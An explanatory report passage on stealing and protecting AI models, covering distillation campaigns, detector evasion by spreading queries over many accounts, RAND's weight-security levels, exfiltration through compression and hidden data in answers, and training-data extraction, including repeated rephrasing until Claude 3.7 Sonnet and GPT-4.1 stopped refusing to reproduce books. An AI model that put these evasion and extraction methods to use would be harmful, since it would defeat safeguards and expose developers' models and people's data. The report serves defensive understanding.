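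The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated the campaigns.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day and described distillation as neutral and widely used. Moonshot has separately told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes, not distillation.

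The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the American agencies agree. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional bans and breach of the providers' terms. Those terms are contracts, which are hard to enforce against someone abroad who signed up under another name. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobby their government instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim. The companies' position is also awkward, as CyberScoop notes, because authors and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

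In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industry, with Beijing's encouragement. Unlike the companies' accusations, this evidence comes from the Chinese organisations' own documents. It supports the claim that distillation is common, but not the specific charges about fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has since accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

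### Withholding details and limiting accounts

Withholding details protects a provider less against distillation than against the equation-solving attacks. The provider can remove probabilities from its API, but it still has to return the answers, which customers pay for and the student model learns from. Hiding the model's reasoning helps more, but distillers respond by asking the model to reconstruct it, so Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise such requests.

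Rate limits have a similar weakness. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each, which a programmer who uses Claude all day may well exceed within weeks. If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, the same accounts could still have collected all 16 million in a week. A stricter limit would drive away ordinary customers long before it was tight enough to stop the distillers.

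Providers can instead look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, and it is hard to tell that the accounts are connected. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) tests what happens when a detector looks at each client separately. The paper focuses on military systems and critical infrastructure, where an enemy could use a working copy of a model to prepare attacks on the original in private.

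They used PRADA, a published detector that examines the gaps between a client's successive queries and raises an alarm if these depart from the bell curve of normal use. It needs at least 50 queries from a client before it can judge. The attacker had 2,500 queries with which to copy a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers ran four versions of the attack:

| Situation | Attack queries detected | Alarms that were correct |
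|---|---|---|
| One client | 46.2% | 100% |
| 400 clients, each judged separately | 0% | none |
| 400 clients, judged together | 83.1% | 100% |
| 400 clients, judged together, 99% harmless queries mixed in | 99.3% | 1.0% |

When 400 clients took turns, each sent only six or seven queries, too few for the detector to start its analysis. Pooling all the queries solved this problem until the attacker hid the attack among harmless ones. A detector that flagged every query would have roughly matched the apparently high detection rate in the last row, where only 1% of the traffic was malicious.

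This result comes from one detector and a very small model, so the percentages don't apply to Claude or GPT. Hiding useful queries among harmless ones is also expensive. Sending 99 harmless queries for each useful one would have turned 16 million exchanges into 1.6 billion. But a distiller who buys access from a reseller doesn't have to pay for the harmless queries, because the reseller's other customers send them. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests.

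Those resellers, called "transfer stations" in the trade according to the American agencies, also weaken identity checks. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. But checking who opened an account does not reveal who is sending questions through it, and when the company closes one account, the reseller opens another. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see. They also advise watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use and for groups of accounts that are active at the same times. SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who would organise this sharing among competitors or what legal protection they would have.

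### Answers altered in secret

The agencies also recommend altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to SecureWorld, a provider might reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different but correct argument, or vary the style. The student model then learns from worse or less consistent material. The provider isn't supposed to tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would move to another account.

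The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and independent evaluators, who should be told if a provider weakens the answers they receive. Their work can look like distillation. To find out how often a model helps with dangerous requests, a researcher may send thousands of similar prompts, try jailbreaks and ask the model to explain its reasoning. If the provider secretly weakens the answers, the researcher measures a version of the model that ordinary users never see, and might wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability or is unreliable. A researcher who knows about the change can discard the results or ask for unaltered access.

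To give such notice, a provider has to know who is a researcher, and providers already have trouble with people who pose as researchers. A distiller who got into a security research programme would receive both the access and the notice. Providers will probably have to check evaluators individually, which favours established institutes over graduate students with ordinary accounts.

Other customers get no warning, and The Next Web objects that anyone wrongly suspected pays for worse answers without knowing it. Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct suspicions. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags one in a thousand honest accounts. The provider would then alter the answers sent to 900 distiller accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

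Secretly altering a language model's answers sacrifices the integrity of the output to protect the confidentiality of the model. This hardly matters for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but the IET puts integrity ahead of confidentiality in safety applications. A company that builds a language model into a safety-related system would test it with many repetitive prompts, which is the sort of use that attracts suspicion. The company should therefore insist on a contract that rules out undisclosed changes.

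There is little evidence on whether any of these defences work. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges, up from 16 million in February, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The increase could reflect more copying, a longer list of suspects or better detection. Unnamed sources in the same report, dated 26 November, say that the American companies' safeguards have slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI's next flagship model, due that month, was late. New American limits on overseas computing had been in force for only a week, so they can hardly have caused the delay, although they may prolong it. Either the safeguards or the delays common in large software projects would be a better explanation.

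## The parameter file: what it takes to prevent theft

Someone who steals a language model's weights file gets the model itself, whereas distilling the model from its answers produces only an imitation. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards and without anyone watching. Two frameworks from RAND, an American research organisation, describe what it would take to prevent such theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended that framework in July 2026 to the know-how behind the models.

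The IET's guidance covers an attacker who studies the parameters of a machine guard to make it fail, while RAND worries mainly about a thief who uses a powerful model, for instance to carry out cyberattacks. Stolen weights would be useful to both, because they give white-box access as well as the model's abilities.

RAND also thinks that weights are easier to protect than the rest of a system. The file is very large, and hardly anyone needs to read it, since engineers and customers only need to use the model. The model's architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it.

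### Thirty-eight ways in, and five kinds of thief

RAND drew on interviews with about thirty experts to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. Others include bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, storming the building, and plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider control of a computer. The list also includes extraction and distillation, the copying methods covered in the previous section. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though not necessarily to steal weights.

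The experts then estimated which of five classes of attacker could carry out each method. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but not for states. RAND defines five security levels to match the five classes, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attacker it must withstand | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Access control, access logs, a second login factor, encryption, prompt software updates |
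| 2 | A capable professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a search for stray copies; tests by outside specialists |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with some months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them; two people to approve sensitive code; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; no phones near the machines |
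| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and methods ahead of public knowledge | A completely isolated network; protection against side channels; hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. RAND says that systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop the corresponding attackers, but only that someone could "plausibly" claim a level 5 system stops most of them. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

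RAND also asks for independent layers of security, starting with two at level 3 and rising to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If each had a 10% chance of failing against a given attacker, two would fail together 1% of the time and four only 0.01% of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which would not be true if the attacker bribed an administrator with access to three of them. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

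The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, but not on the highest levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND's compromise for level 3 allows at most 100 people to run their own programs on the weights with limited output, 50 to work on them freely in an isolated room, and 20 to copy them.

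### How fast the file can leave

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). A thief who has broken into the data centre and can send out 100 GB a day unnoticed needs 20 days to steal the file, and the security team has that long to catch them. If the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size, or 125 GB, the theft takes 30 hours.

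Developers can slow this down by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. For staff who run their own programs on the weights, RAND suggests a level 3 limit of, for example, 1% of the file's size per year. For the 2 TB file this is 20 GB a year, so stealing the full file would take a century and stealing the compressed one a little over six years. RAND partly anticipated compression by advising developers to assume that the file is effectively at least ten times smaller than it looks. This would cut the limit to 2 GB a year and lengthen the theft of the compressed file to about 60 years.

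At level 4, every connection has a limit of perhaps 5% a year. Hardware enforces it, for instance through a low-capacity cable, because a thief who has taken over the software could switch off a software limit. At level 5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network. At that rate the compressed file could still get out in two and a half months, so RAND also wants several people to review and approve whatever leaves.

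Such limits are hard to combine with selling answers to the public. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text a day. That comes to about 3 TB a day, more than the whole model, and would use up an annual allowance of 100 GB in 48 minutes. The provider could divide the service among some 11,000 separately limited groups of machines, so that a thief who takes over one group gets only that group's allowance. But each group needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves more places to try. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

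This defence does not protect the factory camera from the beginning of this report. The camera's few million parameters take up about 10 megabytes, small enough to email. The defence works only because frontier models are huge, and RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### What compression costs the thief

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but those compressed models have to work well immediately. A thief can accept a model damaged by compression and repair it after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested how much further compression can go when the model can be repaired afterward.

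They divided the weights into small blocks and found a limited set of typical blocks, called a codebook. They then replaced each block with the number of the most similar codebook entry. For example, a block of eight 16-bit weights takes up 128 bits, while an entry number in a codebook of 256 takes up eight, or one bit per weight. They repeated this up to four times on the remaining differences between the original blocks and their replacements. To restore the model, they looked up the blocks and briefly trained the result.

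They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The repair took a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

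The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at about elevenfold compression, possibly because it had received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper's most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because the team lacked the computing power to test that model's answers. Sixteenfold compression with little loss is therefore close to a measured result for one small model, but a guess for a model with a trillion parameters.

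Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief had to hide the weights in the answers that a service sends to its users. In their scenario, the thief has already taken over the server, can read the weights, and controls 200,000 user accounts, about eight times as many as Anthropic attributed to the Chinese distillers. The time in days is

T = M · c / (E · N · s)

M is the size of the file in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits that each user receives a day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, which they put at a tenth. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, their figures give these times:

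| What each user receives per day | Full file | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Adding speech to a text service cuts the time needed to steal a model's weights far more than compression does. A developer can counter this by generating images and sound on separate machines, so that only text leaves the machines that hold the language model's weights.

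They also assume that the provider has a 0.1% chance of discovering the thief on any given day, so a theft that takes T days has a 0.999ᵀ chance of finishing undiscovered. For text alone, that chance rises from 0.25% with the full file to 83% with the compressed one. They concede that a more active thief would be easier to spot. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size leaves half a bit per weight, and at that level the small model's performance had clearly begun to decline.

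Making the weights harder to compress increased the resources a thief needs by only 3 to 10%. A better idea is to keep changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. One method can undo much of this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

They were most optimistic about watermarks. They hid a 128-bit code, enough to record when and where a copy was in use, in the weights of one layer. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. After a theft, the owner can use the watermark to identify which data centre to investigate, but it can't prevent the theft. It's less clear whether the watermark would survive a determined thief, because they didn't test deliberate removal, and rebuilding a heavily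 compressed model changes the weights much more than the extra training did.

### Weights in use

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a chip is using them, when they can't stay encrypted. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine and its administrators can't read. It decrypts the weights inside that area only after proving to their owner that it is genuine and running the agreed program.

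Confidential computing protects weights only if the program inside the protected area is also tightly restricted. RAND wants the hardware to create the decryption key inside that area and never release it. The area should run only signed programs that the developer has checked, and those programs should output only the model's answers. RAND also requires protection against physical attacks, which confidential computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for large models, did not offer in 2024. The experts nevertheless overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was the next step. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists and officials what the field needed most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, which suggests that it was still far from routine.

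Physical attacks are a real weakness of confidential computing. In 2025 academic teams published three, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, against protected areas in server processors from Intel or AMD. Each team placed a small device between the processor and its memory chips. The WireTap and TEE.fail teams recovered keys that a processor uses to prove it is genuine. An attacker with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Guards and locked racks still help, because somebody has to open the server to install the device, but confidential computing was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the people who run the data centre.

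*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes further gaps in confidential computing. It encrypts the traffic between a server's main processor and its GPUs, but the weights are readable in the GPU's own memory, where only access rules protect them. It also slows a model down by about 10 to 20%, and most services run without it. If one machine in a group doesn't support it, the protection is incomplete.

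In Hermes, an earlier attack on such unprotected systems, the attacker monitors the connection between the processor and the GPU and reconstructs the model from the traffic. In TunnelS, another earlier attack, a neighbouring machine uses spare capacity on that connection to read the GPU's memory. Both attacks rely on software that stores the weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, which makes it easy to see where each layer begins.

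CloakLM, a program of about 300 lines, removes this order. It loads the layers in random sequence, scatters each one over random pages of memory, and reshuffles the pages from time to time. It also fills the connection with meaningless traffic, leaving less capacity for a thief. The model runs as before because the computer keeps a map of where everything is. On models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown during normal operation, and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds.

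They then attacked their own system. Without CloakLM, they put 11 GB of a model back in order within about eight hours, but with it they could not do the same for even 64 MB in that time. Those 64 MB consist of 32 pages of 2 MB each, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

Scrambling memory largely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The method is public, and only the random order is secret, which the operator can replace in seconds. It is much weaker than encryption because every page still contains real weights. A thief who can tell from the contents which pages belong together may not have to try every order. If the developers adapted the model from a public one, the thief could probably match most pages to the public version. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they assume that nobody has taken over the server, because anyone who had could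 read the map of the page order.

### Know-how that fits into a sentence

Limits on outgoing data cannot stop the leak of an idea short enough to say in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as an architecture, a training recipe or a way of cleaning data. The same insight may be in code, in a slide for the board and in the heads of everyone who worked on it. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but the most valuable can be tiny. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

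The framework lists 44 attack vectors, most of them taken from the earlier one. Six are new, including former employees, people who look over a researcher's shoulder, and strangers who steer a conversation towards work. The twenty experts who took part worried most about such human methods. They thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or a talkative former employee.

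This is why the framework makes compartmentalisation the central measure. It means dividing knowledge so that each person learns only the part they need. Suppose that each person who knows a technique has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 400 people know it, the chance of a leak that year is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

If only 20 people know a secret, the chance of a leak is about 2%. Better passwords don't reduce this risk, because they don't affect what people say in conversation. Dividing the information into compartments also limits the damage, since anyone who leaks can reveal only one part.

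The separation becomes stricter at each of the five levels. Level 1 adds little to the rules for weights. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At level 3, the company defines the compartments, lists who may enter each, and has its computers enforce the list. At level 4, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments apart, so a foreign state's spy who got hired would see only one. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels.

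Keeping information from other teams greatly hinders research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Level 4 restricts travel and remote work, screens people as they leave, and reviews what they post online. It also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, partly because an assistant with access to all the code can reveal one team's secrets to another. Level 5 adds living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some of these measures would take years to prepare and might need government support. The experts mostly agreed that the top levels were very expensive but necessary against the strongest states. They disagreed about whether any particular secret justified the expense.

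Many training methods aren't worth protecting strictly, because other people discover the same ones. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A stolen technique that halves the computing power needed for training is therefore worth about eight months of ordinary progress, and less if the thief lacks the computers to use it. Keeping such techniques secret also does little for safety in the IET's sense, because a more efficient way to train a model helps a competitor build one but rarely shows anyone how to make an existing system fail. This gives little support to the IET's advice to hide training methods as strictly as known limitations.

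### What developers promise and who can check

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for sensitive access. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and similar attackers, but not states that specifically targeted it or the most sophisticated insiders. This was close to RAND's level 3, though that level does cover theft by a senior researcher.

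Outsiders can't easily verify such a promise. RAND says that its levels are not a standard and come with no procedure for certifying compliance, so two companies that both claim level 3 may mean different things. Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, just ahead of a tamper-proof hardware module for weights. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and would gain from more demand for them, but the specialists are probably right that auditing methods matter. A convincing test needs the kind of elite outside team that RAND prescribes at level 3, with access to the design, the code and an employee's login.

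Security also gets harder to check as it improves. At level 4, the details of the security system are confidential, and the company hides some of its monitoring even from most employees. This secrecy is a sensible defense against spies, but the public then has to rely on an auditor who has seen everything and can publish very little of it.

### Few known thefts

By 2024, RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cites Meta's LLaMA, in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Neither leak required breaking into a data centre. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and somebody put it online. Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers would have prevented both leaks, but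 guards and isolated networks would not have.

The low number of known cases is weak evidence that weights are safe. Both cases became known because someone published the file, and a thief who wants to use a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

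Some developers publish their weights deliberately, after which, as RAND points out, guarding the copies is pointless. They can't take the model back, see what people do with it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. But anyone can examine the model or run it on their own computers, where no provider can secretly alter its answers. A company that builds a machine guard also benefits because it can test the exact model it will install. A guard adapted from a public model is more exposed to transfer attacks, though, however well the company protects its own version.

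## Training text recovered from ChatGPT and later models

A model can reproduce parts of its training data in its answers, so guarding the servers that hold its weights doesn't keep that data secret. The IET wants organisations to protect their data sets for as long as the system exists. Thieves can steal training material from the companies that supply it, but researchers have recovered training text from commercial language models with only a customer's access.

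In training data extraction, an attacker gets the model to output training text that the attacker didn't have. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that these attacks can build on other attacks. For example, an attacker who has copied a model through its interface can use the copy to look for the original's training data.

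### How a model comes to store text

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text through adjustments to its weights that make the correct token more probable. It mostly learns patterns that many texts share, but it can also memorise a particular passage, storing it in the weights so closely that it can reproduce it.

Suppose that a passage has 50 tokens and that the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%. The chance that it produces the whole passage correctly is

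0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

A model that guessed each token correctly with a probability of 50%, which would still be good guessing, would have about a one in a quadrillion chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right. A model that outputs 50 tokens of a known text exactly has therefore almost certainly memorised them, unless the text is trivial, like a list of numbers.

Models are more likely to memorise repeated text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that passages that appeared many times in the training data were easier to extract. Training on the same data several times has a similar effect. Larger models also tend to memorise more. In Meta's LLaMA family, copied passages made up 0.29% of the 7-billion-parameter model's output and 0.79% of the 65-billion-parameter model's output.

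Models also memorise some unusual text. The recovered text included a Bitcoin address and web links containing random characters, which a model could not have predicted from general patterns. This matters because the unusual part of a document, such as a phone number, is often the sensitive part. The examples don't prove that models memorise unusual text more readily than ordinary text.

For Pythia, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, the estimated number of extractable passages was about 6.76 million whether or not the developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Nasr and colleagues think the removal was too coarse to make much difference.

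### ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI kept ChatGPT's training data secret, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the model had copied or invented a plausible passage. To check, Nasr and colleagues combined four public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte substitute and indexed it so that they could search for any phrase quickly. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose 50 because they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, in news articles written after the collections, and they doubled that length to be safe.

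At first ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, looked safer than any other model tested. Only 0.02% of its output consisted of passages copied from its training data, because OpenAI had trained it to answer like an assistant rather than continue whatever text it received. Researchers then found that a certain repetitive request made the model drop its conversational style, produce text like that of ordinary web pages, and emit training data about 150 times as often.

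Researchers spent $200 to recover more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text from ChatGPT, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included computer code, whole poems and paragraphs from novels. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained real details from the training data, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

Their method could confirm only text that was already in public collections, so it probably missed a lot. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found copies of 150, while the 9 terabytes of public collections contained only 70. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, a rough extrapolation from a much smaller model, GPT-Neo.

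The researchers ran a standard memorisation test on 1,000 of the passages that ChatGPT had just reproduced, giving it all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. A tester with access only to the finished product could easily have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing, which makes this the most worrying result for anyone who has to approve a model.

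The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November. CPO Magazine wrote that OpenAI had made no public statement about the report but had reportedly patched the problem. ChatGPT then began to flag the requests as breaches of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. A rule against the requests does little to stop attackers, who have no reason to follow it, but a filter that blocks the requests stops this attack.

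*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' account for general readers, warns that such a filter blocks the exploit without fixing the vulnerability, because the memorised text remains in the weights and a completely different prompt may extract it. Keeping the exploit secret wouldn't have worked for long either. Several other people had noticed the strange behaviour in early August, though they didn't realise that the output was training data.

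### Whole books in 2025

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many slightly altered versions of the first request until one worked.

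They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, the best run with each model gave these results:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
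| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers tried to extract 13 books older than the models. They recovered over 94% of each of four books, including *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most runs across the four models yielded less than 10% of a book. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data. None of the models could continue it, which is good evidence that the other passages had been memorized.

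Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against comparing the models, so the table doesn't rank the companies. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but they got more text out of it by starting again at each chapter and repeating requests it had refused. Its 4% therefore reflects how well its safeguards resisted one method, and is weak evidence of how much it had memorised.

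The researchers notified all four providers on 9 September. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report; the paper mentions no reply from xAI, the maker of Grok. By the end of November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

These results matter more for revealing what is in a secret data set than as a way to pirate novels, which doesn't require spending $120. A long, nearly exact passage is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, even if the developer hasn't disclosed it. In two American copyright cases, the judges noted that the authors suing had no convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Extraction can supply such evidence, so a developer can't rely on secrecy to hide which works it used.

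### Testing for a single record

Membership inference can do harm even though the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training set also learns the diagnosis.

A simple test measures how well the model predicts the record, since models usually predict their training text better than new text. But some texts are easy to predict anyway. The strongest attacks correct for this with reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then compares how likely the target's score s is in each group:

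Λ = p(s | with the record) / p(s | without the record)

A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training set. The attacker has to imitate the target's architecture and training method to compute Λ, so keeping these confidential makes the attack harder.

A test is useful only if it rarely flags people whose files were not used. Suppose an attacker has the files of 100,000 people, and the hospital used 1,000 of them. The true-positive rate is the share of those 1,000 that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other 99,000 that it flags.

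| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The test in the first row finds six times as many patients, but nearly all the people it flags were not patients. The test in the second row is much more dangerous because half of the people it flags were patients. Researchers therefore measure how many members a test finds at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

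It is hard to tell whether a large language model was trained on a particular record. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that this is because training only once on each of billions of texts may leave little trace of any one of them, and because texts in the training set often resemble texts outside it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that membership in the training set also becomes a vague idea, because a paraphrase can preserve somebody's private information without matching the original text.

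Several earlier claims of success came from badly designed tests. Researchers had taken the members (texts in the training data) from before the model's training date and the non-members from after it, so the two groups differed in subject and vocabulary. *SoK* (2024), a review of these attacks, examined six such data sets and found that a simple word-counting program could tell the groups apart without using the language model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can establish how well an attack works without a proper sample of non-members.

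Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by training the models themselves and randomly choosing the members, the texts included in the training data. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

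After a single pass through a data set of the usual size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model scored only 0.553. Training twice on half the data raised the AUC of a smaller model from 0.620 to 0.744. The AUC averages over all false-positive rates, so it doesn't measure how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than commercial ones, and training 128 imitations of a commercial model would be extremely expensive.

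This is less reassuring for safety-related systems than for chatbots. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that studies have consistently found much greater vulnerability in fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller, specialised data set. A company that builds a machine guard will probably fine-tune a model this way, with several passes through a few thousand images of its own workers. The studies concern language models, so the size of the risk for a camera is uncertain.

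### Limiting the influence of one record

Training a model with differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result. The training program calculates how each example would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

Let M(D) be the model that results from training on a data set D, and let D′ be the same data set without one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

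P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the record can matter. δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models for which the attacker's test gives the answer "this record was in the training set". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

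TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 2, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this gives

TPR ≤ 7.39 × 0.1% ≈ 0.74%

In the hospital example, the attacker would correctly flag at most about seven of the 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 99 other people. If the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, the formula allows a true-positive rate of up to 74%, but most of the people flagged would be false positives.

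The limit applies to every possible test, even if the attacker knows the training method and has the weights and all the other records. Differential privacy therefore fits Kerckhoffs's principle very well. The developer can publish everything except the random noise, which can be discarded.

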